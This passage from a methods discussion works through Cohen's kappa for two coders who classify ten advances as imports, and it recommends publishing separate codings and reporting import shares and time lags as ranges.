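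κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the two coders agree, and pₑ is the share expected by chance. Suppose one coder finds four imports among the ten advances, and the other finds the same four and two more. They agree on eight of the ten cases, and the agreement expected by chance is 48%, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.48) / 0.52, or about 0.62. That is slightly higher than the annotators' kappa, yet the first coder reports an import share of 40% and the second reports 60%.

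The coders should publish their separate answers as well as the version they agree on, because discussion can hide real uncertainty. When the evidence doesn't settle a case, they should leave it undetermined. The range for the share of imports then runs from the share with none of the undetermined cases counted as imports to the share with all of them counted.

The lag should also be reported as a range, with the rule used to set each date. A coder could report that four to seven of the ten advances were imports, and that the four clear borrowings came 4 to 32 years after the source date and 1 to 5 years after the need date.
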